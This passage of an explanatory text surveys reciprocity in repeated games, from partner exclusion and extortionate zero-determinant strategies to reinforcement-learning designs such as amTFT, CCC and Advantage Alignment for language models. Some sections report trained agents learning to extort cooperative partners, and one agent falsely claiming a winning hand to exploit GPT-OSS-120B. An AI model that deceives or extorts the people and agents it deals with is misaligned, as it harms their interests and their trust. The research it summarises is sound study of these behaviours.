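Leaving after one defection is a harsh response to a mistake. In the mixed population described above, where 60% of available partners are defectors, a cooperator who leaves a good partner over a mistake loses about 3.5 points on average while looking for another. Including the loss from the mistake, the pair loses about 8 points, compared with 2 for two contrite players. When good partners are hard to find, players should therefore tolerate more defections before leaving, although this gives a defector more chances to cheat. Permanent expulsion, as in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, makes the problem worse because the person expelled cannot make amends.

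Leaving or excluding someone isn't always possible. A farmer can't easily change neighbours, and a group can't exclude anyone from clean air or national defence. The agents in both learning studies could choose a partner but not refuse one, so they were partly captive too. A cooperator who can't leave still needs some form of retaliation or outside protection.

Exclusion also fails if a defector can return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in online communities, where people can often create new identities easily. Much cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. Treating strangers well from the start would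 help honest newcomers but also reward anyone who cheats and changes names.

Dues can waste less than an opening phase in which both players defect. If a newcomer cooperates while an established member defects, the two get 5 points in total, compared with 2 if both defect. But dues work only if members can tell who is new and have records of everyone else.

With such records, a community could instead charge for new identities. If nobody cooperates with a known defector, Dan needs a new name every time he cheats. Cheating gains him 2 points in the usual game, so a fee above 2 points makes it unprofitable. An honest newcomer pays the fee only once, and it can be less than the 3.8 points that every new partnership loses if it opens with two rounds of defection. But the fee has to rise with the gain from cheating, so where that gain is large, the fee may keep out honest people who can't afford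 it.

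## Tit for tat built with deep reinforcement learning

In most of the games so far, players had two moves, one of which counted as cooperation. In many tasks, however, cooperating takes a long series of actions. In the game Coins, for example, two players move around a 5 × 5 board where red and blue coins appear. Each player owns one colour. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also makes that player lose 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone throughout a game of about 500 steps.

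TFT can't work by copying moves here, because a single move, such as a step to the left, is neither cooperation nor defection. A player who copied the partner's last move would just walk in the same direction. To reciprocate, an agent needs a way to work out what cooperation would look like and whether its partner is cooperating.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the moves, to build a tit-for-tat agent. They called its strategy approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT) and first released it in 2017.

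### Why selfish training ends in defection

The simplest approach would be to train two selfish agents against each other and hope that they discover reciprocity. One obstacle is that reciprocity requires memory, and the board shows where the coins are but not who has been taking whose. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy (a rule for choosing moves) that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for TFT.

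Memory makes cooperation possible, but agents may still not learn it. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average. The agents could see both players' previous moves, so they could have learned TFT or win-stay, lose-shift. But the agents cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice even in a single round, and a game with those payoffs is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. In an evolving population, a few TFT players can do well by meeting each other, but a learner that always faces the same defecting partner can't.

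### How amTFT works

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built the two sides of TFT separately and added a rule for switching between them:

1. Before the game, agents train against each other under two reward schemes. When each agent's reward is its own points, they learn a selfish policy, which in Coins means grabbing every coin. When the reward is both players' points added together, they learn a cooperative policy and collect only their own colour.
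2. During the game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy. It compares each of the partner's moves with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it simulates many continuations from each move, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average points is its estimated gain from deviating.
3. It adds these gains to a running debit and keeps cooperating while the debit is below a threshold.
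4. When the debit passes the threshold, amTFT runs more simulations to choose a number of steps, k. The partner's loss from k steps of defection must exceed α times its gain, where α is greater than 1. The agent plays the selfish policy for k steps, clears the debit and returns to cooperation.

In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner gains 2 points by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation. With α = 1.5 and a threshold of zero, amTFT would respond to one defection by defecting for two rounds. A constant defector would then average 2.33 points a round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if amTFT's estimates are exact and its defection can always reduce the partner's payoff enough, the partner does best by cooperating whenever amTFT does.

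Unlike TFT, amTFT returns to cooperation without waiting for its partner to cooperate first. A constant defector can therefore cheat it again after every spell of retaliation, which in this example leaves amTFT with 0.67 points a round. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each spell to make the next one longer.

Two copies of amTFT with these settings would also get caught in an echo. If Ben defects by mistake, Ann defects for two rounds. Ben is still cooperating in the first of them, so he counts her retaliation as cheating and defects for the next two. When Ann cooperates again, he is still defecting, so she defects for two more rounds. They average 2 points a round, less than the 2.5 that two TFT players average after a mistake. With a threshold above 2 points, the first mistake wouldn't trigger retaliation, but the debit doesn't fade, so a second mistake would start the echo.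 A higher threshold tolerates more mistakes and more errors in the estimates, but it also lets the partner cheat more before amTFT responds. A higher α makes cheating less attractive but also makes false alarms more damaging.

The debit also counts only what the partner gained, so amTFT would never retaliate against a partner that harmed it without benefiting.

### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins and in the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the Atari game Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and makes the other lose 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores. The agents learned from pixels. Selfish agents tried to win every point, while cooperative ones hit the ball gently back and forth.

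They used three measures:

- SelfMatch is what a strategy earns with a copy of itself.
- Safety is what it earns against the selfish policy minus what the selfish policy earns against itself. A negative value means the strategy does worse than it would by defecting, so Safety is exploitability with the sign reversed, measured against one particular cheat.
- IncentC is what a partner earns by always cooperating with the strategy minus what the partner earns by always defecting. It is positive if cooperation pays.

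| | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| **ALLD** | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| **amTFT** | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| **Grim** | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, amTFT kept most of the benefit of cooperation and lost about a quarter as much to a defector as ALLC did. A defector earned 109 points from ALLC but only 32 from amTFT, while a cooperator earned 65 from amTFT. The Pong figures are less certain, because the paper's full payoff table implies that amTFT's Safety was −4 instead of −1 and that cooperators and defectors earned the same from it.

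Grim uses the same cooperative policy but defects forever once its partner makes a move that this policy would not have made. Two agents can both leave each other's coins alone and still take different routes across the board. Grim treats the first such difference as a defection, so even two copies of it end up defecting. Under amTFT, a different route to the same result adds nothing to the debit on average. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that judging moves by their value is much more reliable. That is probably right, but Grim also never forgives, and they didn't test an agent that judged moves as Grim does but later returned to cooperation.

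The Coins payoffs also show that amTFT would have more trouble spreading than TFT did in the simple game. It earned −14 against a defector, while two defectors earned 2 each, so it would have to make up about 34% of a population to start displacing ALLD, compared with 6% for TFT. ALLC earned 65 points from amTFT, slightly more than the 63 amTFT earned from itself. If that difference is real, selection would help unconditional cooperators spread among amTFT agents, whereas among TFT agents their spread depended on drift.

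A fixed defector is an easy test because it doesn't learn to exploit its partner's weaknesses. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also trained new selfish agents in Coins against partners with fixed strategies. The new agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but they learned to cooperate with amTFT, and both sides earned more than two selfish agents would have. This is the best evidence that amTFT discourages cheating, but it comes from only one game. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same test in Pong, but training became too unstable when agents gave distant rewards the weight needed for retaliation to matter.

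### Judging a partner by results

To use amTFT, an agent has to see its partner's moves and simulate their consequences at every step. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed an alternative, CCC, that looks only at the agent's own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and otherwise defects. The threshold is

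(1 − s) × (average reward with a cooperator) + s × (average reward with a defector),

where both averages assume that the agent itself cooperates, and s sets how lenient it is. With s = 0.05 and the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85 points a round.

Suppose Ann and Ben both use CCC and cooperate for nine rounds, and Ben defects by mistake in round 10. Ann now has 27 points, below her threshold of 28.5, so she defects in round 11. Ben has 32, so he keeps cooperating. After that round both have 32, which is above the new threshold of 31.35, and cooperation resumes. The pair loses 2 points in total from the mistake, as two contrite players would, although neither CCC agent keeps track of who was at fault.

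A slip in the first five rounds would be much worse. Neither player would have built up enough surplus, so Ann's retaliation would push both below the threshold. They would then get only 1 point a round from mutual defection, so they would never get back above it. In practice, Peysakhovich and Lerer make the rule more tolerant by simulating a batch of games alongside the real one. Instead of the average reward with a cooperator, they use a low result from these simulations, such as one that 90% of the cooperative games exceed.

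A partner can also help CCC return to cooperation by giving it extra points, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperating while CCC defects. The partner may have to make up CCC's losses, whereas with amTFT it only has to wait out the k steps.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that CCC cooperates fully with a cooperator in the long run, and that a partner that pushes CCC's average below the threshold ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection. But a partner can profit by keeping that average just above the threshold. In the example, it could defect in nearly one round in 20 and average almost 3.1 points. This allowance would never shrink, unlike the one in Longterm TFT.

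CCC was tested in Fishery, a game in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means letting the young ones go. Like a firm in a cartel, each agent knows only its own results. CCC cooperated with cooperators, quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting it, and made cooperation the better choice for its partner.

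It also did about as well as amTFT in Pong, with much less computation. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made losses rarer but larger. Scoring still earned 1 point, but the other player lost 20 points one time in ten instead of 2 points every time, so the average loss was the same. The table shows the results for games of 1,000 steps.

| | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC | Risky Pong: SelfMatch | Risky Pong: Safety | Risky Pong: IncentC |
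|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| **CCC** | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **amTFT** | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky version, CCC lost about four times as much to a defector as amTFT did, and a partner did better by defecting against CCC than by cooperating. After a defector has scored six times, there is still a 53% chance that CCC has lost nothing, in which case its rewards give it no reason to retaliate. amTFT can respond before any loss occurs because it estimates in advance what each move is worth to the partner.

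Longer games would help CCC because its average reward would become more informative. But its guarantees also require that early events don't affect the average in the long run, which is false if a defector can do permanent damage. The guarantees also don't cover a partner that harms CCC without regard for its own payoff.

Judging by results can also punish bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment in which one person split some money by choosing one of two dice to roll, one that usually gave an equal split and one that usually didn't. A CCC agent would penalize someone who picked the fair die and got an unlucky roll. The people in the experiment also relied heavily on the roll, not just on the choice of die. Peysakhovich and Lerer think a good agent would have to consider both the choice and the result, which neither of their strategies does.

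### Later designs

These two strategies are early results from small games. Both depend on two policies trained in advance, and later designs have tried to remove that requirement.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, object that cooperation comes in degrees and that many dilemmas involve more than two players. They trained selfish agents alongside "imitators", which received extra reward for being as nice to others as the selfish agents were. They defined niceness as how much an agent's actions raise another's expected future reward, with older actions counting for less. Imitators made selfish agents more cooperative in Coins and in two five-player games, where players must harvest apples without exhausting the supply or clean a river so that apples can grow. When training continued without imitators, the selfish agents went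 back to free-riding. However, the method fell short of amTFT's nearly perfect cooperation in Coins, and the version that learns to measure niceness for itself requires all players to have the same actions and payoffs.

*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar et al., 2020) adds a status-quo loss, which trains each agent as if both players' last moves will repeat for up to ten steps. An exploited agent is therefore trained as if the exploitation will continue, and it soon defects. This makes exploitation unprofitable, so the agents learn to choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Two such agents cooperated almost perfectly in Coins. An agent trained against a constant defector learned to defect, which protected it. But it also learned to defect against a partner that always cooperated, so the method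 doesn't protect ALLC from agents trained this way.

amTFT ignores harm that doesn't benefit the partner, and it mistakes retaliation for cheating. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) addresses both problems. Its agents, called Reciprocators, keep a balance of how much the partner has helped or harmed them, minus how much they have helped or harmed the partner. If a Reciprocator loses 2 points because of the partner and then makes the partner lose 2 points, the balance returns to zero and the reward for retaliating disappears. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators resist exploitation even by agents that try to influence how a partner learns. But a Reciprocator has to see the whole game, including everyone's rewards. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*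 (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) further develop ways to influence a partner's learning.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent design, which needs only the agent's own rewards and a view of the partner's moves. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to a move. It then uses its own Q-function, which estimates the future reward from each move, to estimate what the outcome would be worth if it were in the partner's place. It adds this value to its own to get a cooperative policy and subtracts it to get a defecting one. The defecting policy tries to harm the partner, whereas amTFT's selfish policy only tries to earn points.

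The agent decides when to switch to defection by keeping a running total of how much less it can expect to earn from the partner's actual moves than from cooperative ones. Better moves reduce the total, but never below zero, so a partner can't build up credit for later cheating. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, clears the total and returns to cooperation.

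Morri and colleagues first tested the cooperative policy without switching in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Its partner learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The partner averaged 3.7 points and the cooperative agent 0.7, so the partner exploited it much as it would exploit ALLC.

They then added switching and tested it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together is best for both players, but hunting alone loses points. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower one gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. The table shows the two players' combined points.

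| | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

When one player exploits the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earn only 4 points between them, so a total of 5.99 means both players cooperated almost all the time. The last column is the most impressive, because the agent induced cooperation without first learning its policies elsewhere. Morri and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, Foolproof Cooperative Learning, which mostly prevented exploitation but produced cooperation only when several agents in the same game used it.

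Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning brings no reward. Agents can also zap each other, which disables the target for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned 14 points in total. PPO earned 18 with the agent that always cooperated and 16 with the switching agent, which zapped much more often. The results varied so much over five runs that these differences may be due to chance. Still, zapping a partner stops it from cleaning, so retaliation is a poor response when the difficulty is dividing up the work.

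These tests also leave some doubt about how well the switching agent resists a cleverer cheat. The length of retaliation is fixed in advance regardless of the partner's gain, so a partner could profit from a single deviation that was valuable enough. PPO did not learn to exploit the switching agent in the simple games, but Morri and colleagues did not train an agent specifically to do so.

These designs are also hard to rank. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the cooperation rate in an experiment depends jointly on the learning algorithm, the agent's memory and how much it values future rewards. Even the size of the Coins board varies, from 3 × 3 in Badjatiya and colleagues' experiment to 8 × 8 in Peysakhovich and Lerer's test of CCC.

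### What the designers decide in advance

Both amTFT and CCC define cooperation as maximizing the two players' total points. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a designer could choose another goal, such as one that also penalizes inequality, without changing the rest of the method. But if the partner is pursuing an incompatible goal, amTFT may treat its honest cooperation as cheating.

They also assume that every way of cooperating splits the points the same way and that any two cooperative policies work together. This is reasonable in Coins, where colour determines who gets what. If the players could split the gains in several ways, each might treat the other's preferred split as a defection. Morri and colleagues relax the equal-payoff requirement slightly. Their agents still cooperated when the two players' points differed, as long as both had the same moves and ranked the outcomes in the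 same order.

amTFT, CCC and Reciprocal Q-Augmentation are all designed for two players, so the agent knows who defected and retaliates against that player. Eccles and colleagues used games with up to five players, but their imitating agents respond to a free rider by contributing less. As in the public goods experiments, this also harms the members who contributed.

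## Extortion of agents that adapt

The selfish learners that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained against amTFT learned to cooperate because cooperation earned them more. A partner can also exploit a learner that adapts this way, taking most of the gains by making unconditional cooperation the learner's best reply while cooperating less often itself. This can work on any agent that looks for its best reply, even one that isn't kind or forgiving.

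### How an extorter fixes the split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after the mathematics they used to find them. The extortionate ones enforce

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

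where s_X is the extorter's average payoff, s_Y is the partner's, P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor, which is greater than 1.

Suppose Ann extorts Ben with χ = 3, using the usual payoffs. Her chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round.

| Previous round | Ann's gain over P, minus three times Ben's | Chance that Ann cooperates next | Change in Ann's cooperation |
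|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is Ann's chance of cooperating in the next round minus her move in this one, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. It is always 1/26 of the second column. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because Ann's cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The second column must therefore also average zero, so Ann gains three times as much as Ben. This holds whatever Ben does, and Press and Dyson proved that remembering more rounds doesn't help him.

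If Ben always cooperates, Ann's cooperation rate x satisfies x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), so she cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. Ben then averages 21/11 points a round and Ann 41/11. The next table compares this with some of his other options in a very long game without errors.

| Ben's strategy | Ben's average | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TFT | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTFT, forgiving one defection in three | 1.54 | 2.62 |
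| ALLC | 1.91 | 3.73 |

ALLC is Ben's best reply. TFT can't be extorted, because it finishes almost level with every partner. But Ann's rule allows equal averages only at 1 point each, so Ben gets no more by playing TFT than he would from mutual defection.

By the earlier definition of exploitability, Ann isn't exploiting Ben, because he earns 0.91 points a round more than his safe policy would give him. But he earns less than the 3 points a round each would get from fair cooperation, and the definition doesn't measure that loss.

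Ann can't raise χ without limit, since Ben's best payoff falls towards 1 and he has less reason to cooperate. Still, Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with χ = 5 against a partner who kept making small changes that raised his own payoff. In every run, these changes eventually gave the extorter her maximum of 3.94 points, while the partner got 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

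If Ben thinks Ann might change her strategy, he can also cooperate less to give her a reason to do so. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Ben can refuse partially. If he cooperates only enough to earn 1.6 points a round, Ann gets 2.8, less than the 3 she would get by cooperating fairly. He gives up about 0.3 points a round, and gains nothing from this if Ann never adapts. A learner that looks only at its own payoff will not consider this option.

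### Why generosity does better in populations

When two extorters with χ = 3 meet, each would have to gain three times as much as the other above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so each gets 1 point. An ALLC player who meets an extorter gets 1.91, so ALLC can invade a population of extorters.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation get started. In the example, extorters can drift into a population of ALLD because they also average 1 point there, and cooperators can then invade the extorters. Extortion is more likely to last when extorters don't meet one another, as when a host species extorts the organisms living inside it. According to *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies are generally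 unstable but can be effective if they recognise their opponents, because they can then treat copies of themselves differently from other opponents.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified generous zero-determinant strategies that do much better. Their baseline is R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of P. If the partner defects, both players earn less than R, and the generous player's shortfall is a fixed multiple of the partner's. For example, if the multiple is 3, ALLD earns 2.23 points against the generous player, 0.77 less than it would get by cooperating. The generous player earns 0.69, which is 2.31 less than R. Two generous players get 3 points each.

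Stewart and Plotkin studied donation games in which payoffs influence imitation only weakly. They proved that selection cannot favour any strategy over a generous one whose multiple is above 1 and at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1), where N is the population size. The upper limit is nearly 2 in a large population. Other strategies can still spread by drift. In simulations of 100 players limited to zero-determinant strategies, populations that began with extortion moved to generosity. When the simulations allowed any strategy based on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

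### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested extortion on 60 biology students. Each played 60 rounds against one of four computer strategies, without being told what kind of opponent they faced. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reports that the payoffs were 10 euro cents per point in the usual game.

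| Computer strategy | Computer's average if the person always cooperated | Computer's actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00 | 2.37 |

The extorters earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extorters and 68% against generous programs. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extorters, it rose only from 30% to 40%, which was not statistically significant. A third of the people playing extorters never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

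Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment. When a participant cooperated ten percentage points less often, the strong extorter lost 0.29 points a round and the participant lost 0.11. More than half of the participants said a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

But the design also made extorters harder to cooperate with. They defected in the first round and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a person had to accept being cheated at least once before cooperation could begin. The generous programs cooperated first and sometimes cooperated again after mutual defection. Some of the resistance to extorters may therefore have been ordinary reciprocity.

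*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result from longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. The players eventually cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous programs, and more than half of the extorters finished with an average payoff above that of mutual cooperation. People may have given in because they had more time to learn, or because they saw no point in punishing a program.

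People also try to extort one another. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paid a bonus to whoever finished ahead. Extorters then held out against attempts to discipline them and their partners gave in, because resistance works only if the extorter has a reason to stop.

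### Shaping how a partner learns

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies by hand. Opponent shaping is a family of methods by which an agent learns to steer its partner's learning. A naive learner changes its strategy, θ₁, to raise its own payoff, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the partner's strategy, θ₂, were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, which instead tries to raise

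V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the next step that a naive partner would take to raise its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁, so LOLA can choose a strategy that makes cooperation more attractive to the partner.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned TFT in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for naive learners. The next table gives average points per round in a separate test of the two methods. Its payoffs are 2 points higher than the originals, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 point and mutual defection 0.

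| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **LOLA** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

A naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner, but LOLA took the larger share, as an extorter would. Foerster and colleagues found that an agent that expected its partner to use LOLA gained nothing by trying to outsmart it, but they warned that agents that search for a strategy in other ways might exploit LOLA.

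LOLA also had to know its partner's exact strategy or estimate it from past moves. In Coins, agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew the partner's strategy, but only about 60% of the time when they estimated it. LOLA also assumes a naive partner, even when the partner is using LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. *LOQA* (2024) outlines several attempted fixes, including COLA, which corrects the inconsistent assumption, and SOS, which mixes LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

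Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained an agent without knowing or assuming how its partner learns. The agent plays many games with the same partner, remembers them all and maximizes its total reward, so it can learn from experience how its actions change the partner's later behaviour. Against naive learners, it first encouraged cooperation and then exploited that cooperation.

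When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, further learning made both cooperate more. The χ = 3 example suggests why. Two such extorters get 1 point each, but either could get 1.91 by always cooperating, so each has a reason to cooperate more. As both do so, the unequal split disappears.

The process also needed naive learners. Groups containing both kinds of agent learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Without naive learners, the agents never saw how a partner's strategy changes in response to theirs, so they could not learn reciprocity.

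Meulemans and colleagues also used this idea to explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent that looked only a few steps ahead learned partly how to shape a naive learner and partly how to respond to another LOLA agent. An agent that looked many steps ahead learned only to extort, and pairs of such agents did badly.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

In February 2026, Weis and colleagues showed that agents can reach cooperation this way without special methods for shaping their partners. Their agents adapt to a partner during a game by reading the game's history, which is called in-context learning. Training changes their networks only between games.

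The agents played 100-round donation games with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy that reacted only to the previous round, with its five cooperation probabilities drawn at random. The learner was not told which kind of partner it had. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPI trains a network to predict the rest of a game and favours the moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. Both methods produced cooperation between learners.

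Weis and colleagues then separated the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it faced and switch to the best reply within the game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the first agent's readiness to adapt to draw it into unfair cooperation.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then made both more cooperative from one game to the next.

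The third step was less reliable with A2C. Those agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection. In the second step, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 points a round, but the PPI extorter earned only about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 point from fair cooperation.

Two further experiments removed parts of the training, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, agents were told at the start of each game whether their partner was a learner or fixed and, if fixed, what its probabilities were. They had little reason to become adaptable because they no longer had to work this out during play. In the other, agents trained only against another learner. For PPI, this version also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so the lack of fixed partners may not explain the whole effect.

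Adaptability lets a partner extort an agent, but it also lets two agents of the same kind escape mutual defection. Making an agent less responsive to prevent extortion could therefore also stop it from learning to cooperate.

### Training language models to reciprocate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied opponent shaping to language models. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even those that started out fairly cooperative.

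Their most demanding game was Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide 10 coins in each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than 10, they share the coins in proportion to those requests. They do best overall if they report their hands truthfully and give all the coins to the winner. After ordinary training, models reported their hands honestly but both asked for all the coins.

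Piche and colleagues instead used a method called Advantage Alignment. An "advantage" is how much better a move turns out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγ × (the agent's recent advantages) × A₂,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ reduces the weight of distant rewards. If the agent has been doing well, training reinforces moves that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, training reinforces moves that harm the partner. This teaches reciprocity without anyone having to define cooperation beforehand. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, every run ended in greed.

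The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent on the left. Cooperators had learned to maximize both players' combined reward, and defectors to maximize only their own.

| | Against a cooperator | Against Advantage Alignment | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 49.9 | 37.1 | 17.5 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 44.9 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| **Defector** | 50.6 | 30.0 | 27.5 |

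The Advantage Alignment agent lost only 1.3 points to a defector compared with its safe policy, while the cooperator lost 10. Opponents also scored less by defecting against it than by cooperating. But it took more than its share from unconditional cooperators, and still earned less than another cooperator would have. Unsuccessful training may explain some of this, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour.

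A harder test was to train a new selfish agent against a partner that had stopped learning. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to profit after about 50 training steps. The agent sometimes falsely claimed that its hand had won, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim even when it could have checked it. Against Advantage Alignment agents, the new agent learned to cooperate. This is stronger evidence than the scores against defectors, because the new agent had the chance to find weaknesses.

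### Unfamiliar partners

Cooperation reached through mutual extortion has had only limited testing outside the groups of agents that learned it. Meulemans and colleagues found that their agents could bring agents trained with a different learning-aware method to cooperate, so the behaviour doesn't always depend on identical training. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained with Advantage Alignment also held up against a selfish newcomer. But Piche and colleagues' successful agents all came from one model family, Qwen-2.5. When they used the same settings to train Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs failed. Those runs tested the training method, though, and not how a trained agent would treat unfamiliar agents.

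Partners that can't punish are at greater risk. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents tried to extort their partners early in a game, and defected often once they recognised a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained to shape other language models stopped cooperating sooner with partners that had started out more cooperative. Agents of this kind may therefore cooperate with each other but still not treat an unconditional cooperator fairly.

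Mutual extortion leads to cooperation because both sides keep adapting. An extorter that never adapts will not move to a fairer split, and the agent from Weis and colleagues' first step gave in to such a partner. Training a new extorter against their finished cooperators would show whether those agents had learned to resist extortion or were cooperating only because their partners also gave way.

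## Language-model agents among exploitative partners

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and many customers tried to exploit it. The model was a general assistant trained to help whoever wrote to it. Unlike the agents in the previous two sections, it had no training in reciprocity.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts to anyone who asked

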